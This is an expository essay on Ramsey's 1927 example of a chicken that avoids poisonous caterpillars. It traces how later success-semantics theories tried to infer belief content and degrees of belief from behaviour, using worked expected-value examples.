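# Inferring Beliefs from Behaviour: Ramsey's Chicken and Caterpillar Example

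## Ramsey's example and the ideas it needs

Inferring beliefs from behaviour means working out what a person, an animal or a machine takes to be true from what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Someone who takes an umbrella presumably believes that it may rain. We can ask a person what they believe, but we can't ask a chicken. In 1927 the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote that we may say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar is poisonous, and mean only that it leaves such caterpillars alone because of unpleasant experiences with them.

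The example takes up one paragraph of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium in which Ramsey gave the opening paper and the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore replied. Ramsey set the example aside almost at once, but later philosophers developed a theory of belief from it. The example is unrelated to the "Ramsey test", which concerns when to accept a sentence beginning with "if".

### The question of the paper

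Ramsey was a fellow in mathematics at King's College, Cambridge, and had translated Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* while an undergraduate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019). He died in January 1930, aged 26. Much of the 1927 paper is about logic, in particular what words such as "not" and "all" contribute to a belief, but it opens with the question of what it is for someone to judge that Caesar was murdered.

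Ramsey distinguishes the "mental factors" in a judgment from the "objective factors". The mental factors are what goes on in the person, such as a state of mind, words or images. The objective factors are what the judgment is about, such as Caesar and murder in the judgment that Caesar was murdered. The task is to describe both and explain how they connect.

Mistakes make this difficult, because if judging were a relation between a person and a fact, someone who judges that Caesar died in his bed would be related to a fact that does not exist. Bertrand Russell had concluded that a judgment connects the mind with several things at once rather than with a single object. Ramsey agreed, but complained that Russell had not gone on to find out what the connection consists in.

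Ramsey also thought that the apparent problem of truth was only a muddle. To say it is true that Caesar was murdered is, he argued, to say no more than that Caesar was murdered, so truth needs no separate theory. Moore disagreed. Ramsey did think we need to explain what makes a judgment the particular judgment it is, true in some circumstances and false in the rest. The chicken is his first and simplest case.

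### The chicken passage

Ramsey begins by calling "belief" an ambiguous term. The mental factors involved depend on which sense is meant, and the chicken illustrates one possible sense. In that sense, saying that the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous means "merely" that it abstains from eating them "on account of unpleasant experiences". "Merely" excludes anything more, such as a mental picture of a sick chicken or a feeling of conviction. "On account of" means that the unpleasant experiences must cause the chicken to abstain, so a chicken that left the caterpillars alone because it had just eaten would not have the belief in this sense.

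The next sentence applies this to the question of the paper. The mental factors are now parts of the chicken's behaviour, and the objective factors are the kind of caterpillar and poisonousness. Ramsey thought that an exact analysis of the relation between them would be very difficult. For this kind of belief, though, he wrote that one might well accept the view of the pragmatists, philosophers who explain thought by its bearing on action. The chicken's actions would be useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous. The four possible cases, for a hungry chicken, look like this:

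| | Caterpillars poisonous | Caterpillars harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken refuses them | Escapes harm: useful | Loses a meal: not useful |
| Chicken eats them | Comes to harm: not useful | Gains a meal: useful |

Refusing pays in exactly the cases where the caterpillars are poisonous. By the same reasoning a chicken that eats them believes them harmless.

Ramsey then generalises from caterpillars to any proposition *p*. Actions that are useful if, and only if, *p* is true "might be called a belief that *p*". This is the utility condition. It has to cover what would happen as well as what does happen. Otherwise every useful action would count as a belief in every true proposition, since the action is useful and the proposition is true. *Frank Ramsey’s Anti-Intellectualism* (Marouzi 2024) quotes a reprint in which Ramsey's "any actions" has become "any set of actions". That wording suits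 the idea rather better, since a single refusal could have many different causes.

The condition allows for false beliefs, which the view that judging relates a person to a fact had difficulty explaining. A chicken that refuses harmless caterpillars behaves just as it would if they were poisonous. It has the same belief in both cases, but when the caterpillars are harmless the belief is false and the chicken misses a meal.

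A footnote adds a short argument about useful belief. In steps:

1. To believe *p*, in this sense, is to do things that are useful if, and only if, *p*.
2. So "it is useful to believe *p*" means that it is useful to do those things.
3. Doing those things is useful if, and only if, *p*.
4. So it is useful to believe *p* if, and only if, *p*.

This bears on the familiar complaint against pragmatism that a false belief can be useful. Ramsey's argument works, but only because it judges a belief's usefulness solely by the usefulness of the actions it leads to. Belief in an afterlife can comfort a bereaved person, whatever they go on to do. The footnote leaves out this kind of benefit, though the omission hardly matters for a chicken.

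Ramsey first explains the chicken's belief by its past experience, but then states a condition that leaves the past out. Imagine two chickens that refuse the same caterpillars, one because it has tasted them and one because it hatched with a tendency to refuse them. Refusing is equally useful to both birds in the same circumstances, so both meet the utility condition, but only the first fits Ramsey's opening description. He does not discuss this difference. Marouzi points out that in a 1926 paper Ramsey used "habit" for any rule or law of behaviour, including instinct. That suggests he did not think belief in general requires learning, although he was discussing human inference there.

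Ramsey then wrote that he did not wish to belittle this kind of belief, but preferred to discuss beliefs that people express in words, or possibly in images or other symbols, and consciously assert or deny. He took the mental factors in those cases to be words, spoken or imagined, accompanied by a feeling of belief or disbelief. The utility condition is therefore a tentative proposal ("it might well be held") about one sense of "belief", not a general test. Moore does not mention the chicken in his reply, which is twice as long as the paper.

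Some of the thinking behind the example returns later, when Ramsey discusses beliefs expressed in words. He argues that disbelieving *p* and believing not-*p* are equivalent because they share many of their causes and effects. He also argues that the importance of beliefs lies in their causes "and more especially their effects". But he warns that no one action always follows from a belief, and that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances.

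### Belief, content, disposition and knowledge

A belief is a state of taking something to be the case. It need not be conscious. For example, most people believe that their kitchen has a floor without ever having thought about it. The content of a belief is what it is about, stated as the condition under which it is true. The belief that these caterpillars are poisonous is true if they are poisonous and false if not.

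Two beliefs can be about the same event and still differ in content. Caesar's death and Caesar's murder were the same event, yet, as Ramsey observes, a person could know that Caesar had died without knowing that anyone had killed him. So we cannot settle what an animal believes just by identifying what it reacts to. We can know that the chicken is reacting to a caterpillar without knowing whether it takes the caterpillar to be poisonous, foul-tasting, or simply not food.

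A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions hold, whether or not they ever do. Sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, shows how strongly the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce emphasised this. For Peirce, a habit is a matter of what would happen, and no list of past actions exhausts it. Any chicken in a yard without caterpillars abstains from eating them all day. Ramsey's chicken is different because it would refuse a caterpillar if it were hungry and one came within reach, and somebody has to offer it one to find that out.

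For the difference between belief and knowledge, Moore supplies a neat test in the reply to Ramsey. "She judges that it is raining, but it is not" describes an ordinary mistake. "She knows that it is raining, but it is not" is a contradiction. Knowledge therefore requires truth, and belief does not. Truth alone is not enough, however. Suppose a chicken eats a striped caterpillar, falls ill that afternoon from bad grain, and refuses striped caterpillars ever after. If they happen to be poisonous, its belief is true, but by luck, and most people would hesitate to call it knowledge. (Ramsey later proposed, in a short note, that knowledge also needs a reliable process, meaning a way of forming beliefs that mostly yields true ones.)

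Philosophers have given two main accounts of what sort of state a belief is. On the first, a belief is a pattern of action, or a readiness for it. Engel traces this view from the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain, who defined belief as that upon which a man is prepared to act, to Peirce. Bain was arguing against an older tradition that placed belief in consciousness. David Hume had identified belief with the vividness of an idea, and Walter Bagehot called it an emotion of conviction. The second account, in its modern form, leaves out the vividness and the emotion and treats a belief as a representation, a state inside the believer that stands for how things are and helps to produce their actions.

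If a belief is a pattern of action, the chicken's refusals to eat the caterpillars are part of the belief, and anyone who knew what the chicken would do in every situation would know everything about what it believes. If a belief is an inner representation, the refusals are evidence of an unobserved cause, and someone could infer the wrong belief from them.

Many views fall in between. Peirce, for example, did not think that every habit was a belief. In a passage Engel quotes, he contrasts a man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first with a man who believes that fire is dangerous. The first man will probably not think of his left leg when he imagines dressing, but when the second imagines a fire bursting out beside him, he also imagines jumping back. On this view, a belief affects what someone imagines as well as what they do. We cannot tell from a chicken's refusals alone whether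 anything like this happens in the chicken. Ramsey also moved towards a mixed view. In words the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, by 1929 he was describing a belief as a "map by which we steer", which makes it both a representation and a guide to action.

Scholars still dispute how far Ramsey took his pragmatism about belief. According to Marouzi, Richard Holton and Huw Price read him as explaining only some beliefs, such as general ones, by their role in action, and treating beliefs about particular facts more traditionally. Cheryl Misak reads him as a pragmatist about all beliefs, and if she is right, the chicken differs from a human believer mainly in having no words.

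### Where the example came from

Ramsey wrote that his pragmatism was "derived from Mr. Russell". The Stanford Encyclopedia names two books that influenced the paper, Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) and a volume of Peirce's essays, *Chance, Love and Logic* (1923). Russell had tried to explain meaning partly through the effects of mental images, which were supposed to be "appropriate" to what the images meant. Critics found the word "appropriate" obscure. One can read the utility condition as making this word exact, so that "appropriate" means useful in exactly the circumstances where *p* holds.

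Peirce came closer still in a text of 1904 that Engel quotes, where he described belief in a proposition as a habit of acting in ways that bring desired results "only if the proposition is true". Ramsey wrote "if, and only if", which excludes some beliefs that Peirce's wording allows. Whenever refusing caterpillars is useful only if they are poisonous, it is also useful only if they are poisonous or blue. Taken as a definition, Peirce's formula would therefore also attribute the vaguer belief that they are poisonous or blue. Ramsey's excludes that belief, because refusing a harmless blue caterpillar is not useful. The similarity does not prove that Ramsey had read the 1904 text.

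Behaviourism was also influential at the time, but Marouzi places Ramsey with the pragmatists, who thought that habits could be flexible and intelligent. The American behaviourist psychologist John Watson held that a person is the sum of the habits acquired since birth, and that habits are chains of reflexes without intelligence. Ramsey sounds like Watson when he calls the mental factors of a belief "parts of the chicken's behaviour", but his remark that no uniform action follows from a belief supports Marouzi's reading.

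Ramsey's chicken may have come from the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, who raised chicks in his study in the 1890s. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan describes taking the eggs from the hen two or three days before hatching and putting them in an incubator, so that no parent could teach the chicks anything. The chicks pecked at nearly everything, including sand, the capital letters on a newspaper, each other's toes and a burning cigarette end. They chased and ate bits of red-brown wool as if they were worms. One chick, Blackie, snapped up a hive-bee, dropped it, shook his head, wiped his bill repeatedly and ignored that bee from then on. A few hours later he caught and swallowed a small humble-bee, so the bad experience had put him off one insect but not bees in general. Morgan concluded that chicks have no inherited acquaintance with the nature of anything and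 must find out by trying.

Morgan also gave his young birds the foul-tasting caterpillars of the cinnabar moth, and reported that none avoided them before trying one. C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards retell a similar story in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923). One of Morgan's chickens seized a caterpillar striped yellow and black, found the taste offensive, and afterwards left similar caterpillars alone. They explain that seeing, seizing and tasting had once occurred together, so the sight alone now affects the chicken enough like the whole episode to stop it from seizing, whether or not any image of the taste comes back.

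*The Meaning of Meaning* retells Morgan's example of a chicken that has a bad experience with a caterpillar and later refuses one, which is almost exactly Ramsey's example. Ramsey could easily have heard it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he knew Ogden and Richards before he went to university, discussed their theory with them in 1920, and reviewed the book unfavourably in 1924. But he names no source for the chicken. The retelling comes from a later edition, which calls Morgan "the late Professor" and cites works of 1925 and 1926 in nearby notes, so it does not show what was in the text Ramsey reviewed. Their caterpillar also only tastes bad, whereas Ramsey's is poisonous. Ramsey's example probably came from Morgan through Ogden and Richards, but this is unproven.

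### What the example leaves open

The change from bad taste to poison matters. Ramsey's chicken has had "unpleasant experiences", but an unpleasant experience does not by itself teach it that the caterpillars are poisonous. If every caterpillar of that sort is both foul and poisonous, the chicken will refuse the same ones whether it believes they are foul or believes they are poisonous, so its refusals alone do not show which belief it has.

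The chicken's behaviour may also not show how strong its belief is. In this paper, Ramsey deals only with full belief and full disbelief, and leaves partial belief to the theory of probability. But a bird that is nearly certain of the danger and a well-fed bird that slightly suspects it may both walk away. A sceptic can even doubt that the chicken believes anything. Perhaps the sight of stripes now disgusts it, as a smell can disgust a person, without its taking anything to be the case. If it does have a true belief, something still has to distinguish knowledge from luck. The chicken's past seems the natural place to look for that difference, and perhaps for the content of the belief too, but Ramsey left the past out of his condition.

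## What the chicken believes when it refuses the caterpillar

According to Ramsey's utility condition, the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous if refusing them is useful when, and only when, they are poisonous. This roughly holds for a moderately hungry chicken in an ordinary yard. But it is easy to find cases where refusing harmless caterpillars is useful, or where refusing poisonous ones is not.

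Refusing the caterpillar can be useful even if it contains no poison. Its skin might be too tough for the chicken to digest, or somebody might have put a perfectly wholesome caterpillar on a fish hook. And if the chicken is starving, has nothing else to eat, and the poison would cause only an hour's discomfort, refusing a poisonous caterpillar may kill it. Poison is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the refusal to be useful, but Ramsey's condition requires it to be both.

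One defence is to exclude such cases as abnormal, but then we have to say which cases are abnormal. If we exclude every case in which the caterpillars are poisonous but refusing them isn't useful, or refusing them is useful but they aren't poisonous, the condition holds only because we have excluded every counterexample. By excluding different cases, we could make the same refusals express the belief that the caterpillars are striped, or even an unrelated belief, such as that it is Tuesday.

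A better defence looks at more than one action. A chicken that refuses a caterpillar because of the hook would presumably eat it once somebody took the hook out. Ramsey wrote of "actions" in the plural, and most later theory develops this idea.

### Poisonous, nasty or to be avoided

Hooks and famines are rare. A more serious problem arises in the most ordinary yard, where every striped caterpillar is both foul-tasting and poisonous. Here are three beliefs that the chicken might have about them:

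| Belief about striped caterpillars | True if | What a hungry chicken with other food does |
|---|---|---|
| They are poisonous | Eating one causes illness | Refuses them |
| They are nasty | They taste foul | Refuses them |
| They are to be avoided | The chicken is better off not eating them | Refuses them |

In this yard the poisonous caterpillars are also the nasty ones, so watching the chicken can't tell us which it believes a caterpillar to be. To separate the two beliefs, we have to imagine caterpillars that are only poisonous or only nasty. Refusing a poisonous but tasteless caterpillar is clearly useful. If the chicken refuses a nasty but nourishing one, it misses a meal but avoids a bad taste, and whether that is useful depends on how much a bad taste matters. So the utility condition slightly favours "poisonous" over "nasty".

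Ramsey's condition favours "to be avoided" over both. The chicken is better off not eating the caterpillar on the hook, and refusing it is useful. The starving chicken is better off eating, and refusing is not useful. "To be avoided" fits every case because "the chicken is better off not eating it" means almost the same as "refusing it is useful". Applied strictly to the refusals, then, the condition attributes to the chicken the belief that the caterpillars are to be avoided. "Poisonous" adds a reason for avoiding them, which the refusals alone do not supply.

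González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, finds the same pattern in a person reaching for a drink. If the belief "I can drink from that glass" means that an attempt to drink from it now will succeed, then by definition the belief is true exactly when the attempt succeeds. Perhaps some animals represent the world only in this way, as things they can or cannot do. But it is unclear how to get from there to ordinary beliefs, such as that the glass contains water or that the caterpillars are poisonous.

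### Adding desires and other beliefs

In 1990 the philosopher Jamie Whyte published "Success Semantics", a repaired version of Ramsey's idea. Whyte's definition, quoted by Nanay (2012) in *Success semantics*, says that a belief's truth condition is whatever "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the action" that the belief and the desire would together cause. Whyte meant this to cover all beliefs, including those people put into words, which Ramsey had treated separately from the chicken's.

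The formula replaces usefulness with getting what one wants, and the single refusal with everything the believer would do given one desire or another. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, explain why this should isolate the belief's content. The results of the actions vary with the desire, but one condition in the world makes all of them succeed, and the belief is about that condition.

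A person who believes striped caterpillars are poisonous will keep them out of the salad and away from a toddler, and a murderer with the same belief may put some in a rival's salad. All these actions succeed if the caterpillars are poisonous. A foul taste alone would not kill the rival, and might save them by putting them off the salad. Together, these actions show that the person believes the caterpillars are poisonous rather than nasty, which refusing to eat them could not show on its own.

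The starving chicken is also less of a problem on Whyte's wording. On Ramsey's, a chicken that eats the caterpillars believes them harmless, whereas Whyte's allows that it may believe they are poisonous and eat them anyway because it wants to avoid starving even more than it wants to avoid poison.

But not every desire helps us infer the chicken's belief. If the chicken only wants to avoid being ill, it succeeds by refusing any caterpillar, including the harmless ones, so we can't infer anything about what it believed from its success. The desire that helps is to eat the caterpillar if it is safe and otherwise leave it. A chicken has very few desires to which a belief about poison might be relevant, whereas a person has hundreds.

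We also need to know what the chicken wants, and this threatens to make the theory circular. Whyte explained the content of a belief by the desires it helps to fulfil, and the content of most desires by what they would lead the agent to bring about if its beliefs were true. To avoid the circle, Whyte proposed that we can identify the content of some basic desires without mentioning beliefs. The content of such a desire is whatever both removes the desire and makes the animal more likely to repeat what it did. A good caterpillar ends the chicken's hunger, and the chicken searches the same bush the next time it is hungry. A foul caterpillar may also take away the chicken's appetite, but the chicken does not go back for more.

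Dokic and Engel doubt that there is any such independent account of desires. The Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor was content to leave belief, desire and action as a "package deal". Rumfitt (2016) reports in *Tempered Pragmatism* that Mellor thought we could define the three in terms of one another as harmlessly as physicists do with force and mass. If that is right, nobody can infer the chicken's belief from its refusals without also deciding what it wants.

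What a chicken does also depends on its other beliefs. A chicken that believes striped caterpillars are poisonous will still swallow one at dusk if it mistakes the caterpillar for a worm. Simon Blackburn, in a passage Nanay quotes, observes that however well an agent grasps a fact, there may be "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect her. Ramsey recognised this in a book he drafted between 1927 and 1929 but never finished, where he wrote that a man's actions result from his desires "and the whole system of his beliefs". Rumfitt, who quotes the remark, gives the example that believing it is raining makes most people put on a hat, but would make someone who wanted to do public penance stand bareheaded in the market-place, as Dr Johnson reportedly did at Uttoxeter.

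The standard reply treats beliefs like unknowns in simultaneous equations. Call the belief about striped caterpillars B1. In Nanay's presentation of the reply:

- If B1, B2 and B3 are all true, action A1 succeeds.
- If B1, B4 and B5 are all true, action A2 succeeds.
- If B1, B6 and B7 are all true, action A3 succeeds.

The content of B1 is what it contributes to each action it helps to cause. Suppose a hen refuses a caterpillar because she believes B1 and believes that the thing on the leaf is striped. Later she refuses a bowl of mash because she believes B1 and believes that the mash contains bits of striped caterpillar. A mistake in B1, her belief about the caterpillars, would spoil both actions, whereas a mistake about the thing on the leaf would spoil only the first.

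The method is sensible, but every new equation brings in new unknowns. Rumfitt criticises a related proposal by Michael Dummett on the grounds that we can solve for one belief only if we already know the content of the others. We don't have that knowledge of a chicken's beliefs.

### Obstacles nobody thought of

Someone with no false beliefs can still fail. In Nanay's example, a person goes to fetch cookies from a kitchen cupboard and is right about where the kitchen, the cupboard and the cookies are. But the cupboard door is locked, a possibility the person hadn't considered. Robert Brandom made the general point earlier in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994), writing that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to the guarantee of success. Similarly, a chicken can be right that a green caterpillar is good to eat but fail to eat it because it doesn't know there is a pane of glass in the way.

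Whyte's formula identifies a belief's truth condition with what guarantees success. If all of an agent's beliefs can be true and the action still fail, then no belief has the truth condition that the formula assigns to it.

Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. When the door turns out to be locked, this "no-impediment belief" is the false one. Nanay replies with a dilemma about what such a belief is supposed to be:

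1. Suppose it is the belief that we need in order to be moved to act. Then we may not have it at all. To try the cupboard I must not believe that it is locked, but I need not believe that it is unlocked. People also try things that they merely think have a chance of working, and a true belief that an action has a chance does not guarantee that it succeeds.
2. Suppose instead that it is whichever belief would, if true, make success certain. Then true beliefs do guarantee success, but only because we have defined one of them to do so.

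González de Prado Salas accepts that the guarantee becomes trivial in the second case, but argues that the theory does not become empty, because we can still learn something by comparing the different actions that a belief produces. This seems right, since we can still use the simultaneous equations even if each one is trivially true.

Dokic and Engel defend the guarantee differently, by answering John Perry's objection that it requires people to believe too much. To reach for a glass of water, I would have to believe that gravity has its usual strength, since in space the water would fly out into my face. Hardly anyone thinks this when they are thirsty. Dokic and Engel reply that the belief can be implicit, meaning that the person need not form it, but the experience of acting would justify them in forming it.

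They argue, by analogy with knowledge, that acting successfully is a way of finding out that nothing prevented the action. If I look out of the window and see that it is raining, I am in a position to know that my eyes are working, without having to check them first. Similarly, if I pick up a glass, I am in a position to know that nobody had glued it to the table, although I never considered the possibility.

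The analogy is attractive, but González de Prado Salas points out that it covers only actions that succeed. When the glass is glued down and I tug at it in vain, my experience does not justify the belief that the glass is free. If anything, it justifies the opposite. Yet the failures threaten the guarantee, and explaining them within the theory requires a false belief. Dokic and Engel have supplied only the true beliefs behind successful actions, so the objection looks decisive.

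González de Prado Salas then grants, for the sake of argument, that agents somehow represent the absence of every obstacle, and finds that the theory still has a problem. The example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. If it is true, I should be able to cook fresh pasta in the pot, unless the pasta is rotten. Success therefore depends on the water boiling and the pasta not being rotten, but only the first condition is part of what I believe. Comparing cooking with another action the belief could lead to, such as using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, removes the second condition, because rotten pasta doesn't affect the thermometer. Salt in the water does affect it, but salt doesn't spoil the cooking, so the comparison also removes the condition that the water is unsalted.

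Very low air pressure, however, spoils both, because the water then boils at a much lower temperature. We can look for a third action that low pressure would not spoil, but all three may share another obstacle, such as someone knocking the pot over. However many actions we compare, nothing guarantees that we have removed every condition that does not belong in the content.

This problem is worse for animals and young children, since they have few actions to compare. Suppose the chicken only ever acts on its belief about the caterpillars by leaving them and eating something else. That succeeds only if there is something else to eat. Since this condition holds whenever the action succeeds, comparing actions can't remove it. The theory therefore implies that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and that there is other food about, which is surely not what it believes about caterpillars.

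### Settling for less than a guarantee

Blackburn drops the guarantee that actions based on true beliefs succeed, so a locked cupboard is no longer a counterexample. In Blackburn's version, when such an action succeeds, and not by accident, it does so because the world was as the agent took it to be. Blackburn applies this to the parts of a belief rather than the whole. Roughly, an element in someone's thinking refers to a certain thing if, when the actions it helps to produce succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing.

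This account fairly clearly makes the chicken's belief one about caterpillars, since something about them explains why refusing them benefits the chicken when it does. It is less clear how the account could settle whether the content is "poisonous" or "nasty", because the refusal spares the chicken both the illness and the taste. González de Prado Salas also doubts that we can pick out what explains a success without bringing in our own interests. When a bird catches an insect, we may mention the insect's path and leave out the air, or, if we are studying flight, do the reverse. Blackburn asks for the total explanation, but that would include the air and everything else, which brings back the unwanted conditions. González de Prado Salas does not call these objections decisive, and they are weaker than the one against implicit beliefs, because we do often agree about what explains a success.

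We naturally say that the chicken escaped illness because it was right about the caterpillars. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that if being right about them just consists in a link with success, it can hardly explain the success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends Ramsey, Blackburn and others against this objection, arguing that a belief's content can still be a good explanation of why an action worked.

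Nanay weakens the theory in two ways. The first is to restrict it to what Nanay calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide a bodily movement. To pick up an apple, for example, I must represent its position, size and weight. Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, using a demonstration in which people put on goggles that shift everything to the left and throw a basketball at a basket. They miss, adjust, and start to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. What guides their throws cannot be a belief, because it changes during this readjustment while their beliefs about the basket's position, and how it looks to them, stay the same.

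The other change is that a correct representation only has to make success more likely:

P(success | the representation is correct) > P(success | the representation is incorrect)

A belief's being true must make success more likely whatever else is going on in the agent's mind, which deals with Blackburn's problem of "rubbish in the head". This allows for obstacles that prevent success. For example, an apple may explode when I touch it, but I was still more likely to grasp it if I was right about where it was.

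González de Prado Salas tests Nanay's theory on a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. Suppose the frog represents the fly as being at a particular point. Its shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is there. But if the frog is in the northern hemisphere, its shot is also more likely to succeed if the fly is in the northern hemisphere, and nobody wants to say that the frog represents that. The fly being slightly to the right of the point also makes success more likely, since wind might push the tongue that way. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't solve the problem, because that condition is "the fly is at that point, and there is no wind, and no leaf is falling in between", and so on, which brings back the list of obstacles that the theory was meant to avoid.

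Even if Nanay can answer this, the theory does not account for the chicken's belief that the caterpillar is poisonous. Nanay presents the restriction to simple states as a return to Ramsey, and ends by mentioning the chicken. But the theory gives these states very little content. If Judy slaps Archibald Leach, she slaps Cary Grant, since they are the same man. Nanay accepts that the state guiding her hand represents only where the face is and how it is turned, and leaves the man's identity to her beliefs. The state guiding a chicken round a caterpillar would likewise represent where the caterpillar is. The poison makes no difference to how the chicken must place its feet, so some other state would have to represent it, and Nanay deliberately leaves such states out of the theory.

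### Evidence as well as action

Mellor tried to keep Ramsey's link between truth and success by adding the words "in its circumstances". Suppose I want a cider, believe the pub is open, and walk there. An open pub does not guarantee me a cider, since it may have run out. Mellor claims that in the circumstances, whatever they are, I get my cider if and only if the pub is open.

Rumfitt asks which circumstances these are. If they are the ones in which I get a cider just when the pub is open, the claim is empty, as it was when we excluded awkward caterpillars. Rumfitt finds a more substantial answer implicit in Mellor's essay, that they are the circumstances in which my belief and my desire are each necessary, and together enough, to send me to the pub. These circumstances are rather special, because I must really crave cider, nothing else must be able to get me out of my armchair, and I must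 believe that I have money and that the pub has cider. But on this reading the claim is false. I may believe that I have money when I am penniless, and then I get no cider even though the pub is open. Or the pub may be shut and a friend in the car park may give me a bottle.

Rumfitt thinks Mellor went wrong by looking only at what a belief leads to and ignoring what it responds to. Mellor had endorsed R. B. Braithwaite's view that believing something is being disposed to act as if it were true. Someone who is pretending has that disposition too. A man can put up his umbrella in bright sunshine and say it is raining, but if he can plainly see that it is dry, we do not conclude that he believes what he says. A believer must, for the most part, be sensitive to evidence.

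This leads Rumfitt to a "tempered" pragmatism, which drops the attempt to explain content purely in terms of action. He takes for granted that a belief that *p* is true if, and only if, *p*. He then explains why a statement has one content rather than another by asking which truth and falsity conditions best fit the way competent speakers use it, including, importantly, what they infer from it. An occasional locked cupboard does not undermine this account, because the fit can be good despite some exceptions.

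The drawback is that "best fit" is much vaguer than "if, and only if". Rumfitt explains it for sentences containing "if", and a chicken has no sentences, but the point about evidence still applies to it. If the chicken kept refusing striped caterpillars however many it had eaten without harm, we would have some reason to doubt that it believed anything about poison.

### What more behaviour would settle

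Mellor's pub example also suggests how to narrow down what the chicken believes in practice. The belief that the pub is open and the belief that it has cider both contribute to a trip for cider, so we cannot tell them apart from that trip. If the person wants a beer instead, only the belief that the pub is open still matters. Similarly, to tell whether the chicken believes the caterpillar is "poisonous" or "nasty", we need a situation in which only one of the two would matter to the chicken.

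Changing the food could help show whether the chicken thinks the caterpillars are poisonous or just taste bad. Suppose it has learned from eating bitter grain in sweet mash that the mash hides a bad taste, and we now offer it striped caterpillars in the mash. It still has a reason to refuse them if it thinks they are poisonous, but not if it thinks they only taste bad. This test assumes the chicken also believes that mash hides the taste but does nothing about poison, and we would have to test for that belief separately.

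We could also change what the chicken most wants by letting it get hungrier. It would fairly soon eat a caterpillar it thought merely nasty, but would eat one it thought poisonous only when starvation was the greater danger. This test is suggestive at best, because a revolting taste and a mild poison might put the chicken off for equally long.

A new situation can show how far the avoidance extends. If a striped caterpillar lies between the chicken and its grain, a chicken that thinks the caterpillar is only dangerous to eat can step over it. One that makes a wide detour seems to think the caterpillar is dangerous to touch or be near, which its refusals to eat would not have shown.

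Evidence could also help distinguish a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous from a belief that they taste nasty. We could feed the chicken striped caterpillars that taste as foul as ever but never make it ill. Its reluctance should fade if it had thought them poisonous and not especially nasty, but not if it had thought them nasty, since every mouthful would confirm that belief. Left to itself, the chicken would never learn that these caterpillars are harmless, because it would refuse to eat them.

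If the chicken refuses the caterpillar however we vary the taste, the chicken's hunger or the consequences, it has given no sign of having a reason, and its behaviour supports only "to be avoided". If its refusals change as they would if it believed the caterpillar was poisonous, then "poisonous" is a much better description. No single test is conclusive, so the tests have to be considered together, like the simultaneous equations.

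Even then, it is hard to think of anything a chicken could do that would show whether it believes that the caterpillars are poisonous or that they make chickens ill. A person could show the difference by looking for an antidote or by warning the neighbours that their dog was at risk. The chicken's past might settle the question, if what a belief is about depends on how the animal acquired it. Or there may be nothing to settle, because the chicken's state is less specific than our vocabulary, just as Judy's aim is the same whichever of his names the man is using.

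A further complication for the hunger test is that a chicken that finally eats the caterpillar may have thought it nasty all along, or only possibly poisonous. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* argues that success semantics doesn't account well for beliefs held with less than full confidence.

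## How strongly the chicken believes it

A chicken's degree of belief that the caterpillars are poisonous is a number from 0 (certain they are harmless) to 1 (certain they are poisonous). We can infer very little about this number from a single refusal to eat one.

Suppose that eating a harmless caterpillar is worth +1 to the chicken, eating a poisonous one is worth −10, and refusing is worth 0. Let *p* be its degree of belief that this one is poisonous. The expected value of eating is the average of the two outcomes, each weighted by how strongly the chicken expects it:

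(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*

This falls below zero when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 0.09, so a chicken that goes by expected value will then refuse the caterpillar. Such a chicken with a degree of belief of 0.1 thinks the caterpillar is nine times as likely to be harmless as poisonous, but it still refuses, just as a chicken certain of the poison would.

Eating the caterpillar is much more informative than refusing it. A chicken that eats it must have a degree of belief of 1/11 or less that it is poisonous, whereas one that refuses could have almost any. This is a difficulty for the utility condition, which counts a chicken that refuses the caterpillar as believing it is poisonous, even if the chicken thinks it is probably harmless.

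### Making the chicken hungrier

The hunger test can tell us more, if we note the point at which the chicken starts to eat. Call the value of a harmless meal *m* and the harm done by a poisonous one *h*. The chicken switches from refusing to eating when the two sides balance:

(1 − *p*) × *m* = *p* × *h*, so *m* = *h* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of poison. If the harm is 10, a chicken with a degree of belief of 0.1 starts to eat when a meal is worth just over 1. At 0.5 it waits until a meal is worth 10, and at 0.9 until a meal is worth 90. So the hunger test responds to the strength of the belief.

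Unfortunately it responds just as much to the harm. Suppose we somehow know that a chicken starts to eat when a meal is worth 5 to it. Any of these birds would do that:

| Degree of belief in poison | Odds of poison | Harm the bird expects from poison | Starts to eat when a meal is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 5 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 1 to 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/11 | 1 to 10 | 50 | 5 |

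The first bird is fairly sure that the caterpillar will give it a mild stomach ache. The last bird thinks the caterpillar is almost certainly harmless but dreads being poisoned. Both refuse and eat at the same levels of hunger, so repeating the test would not tell them apart. Choice depends on belief and value together, so different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. Trained AI agents have the same ambiguity. We can simply ask language models for a probability, but they raise different problems.

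A chicken can have a switching point without any doubt that the caterpillar is poisonous. The calculation assumes that a poisonous caterpillar has no food value. If the caterpillar is filling as well as poisonous, a chicken that is certain of the poison will eat it once the meal is worth more than the harm. If the harm is 5, this chicken also switches when the meal is worth 5.

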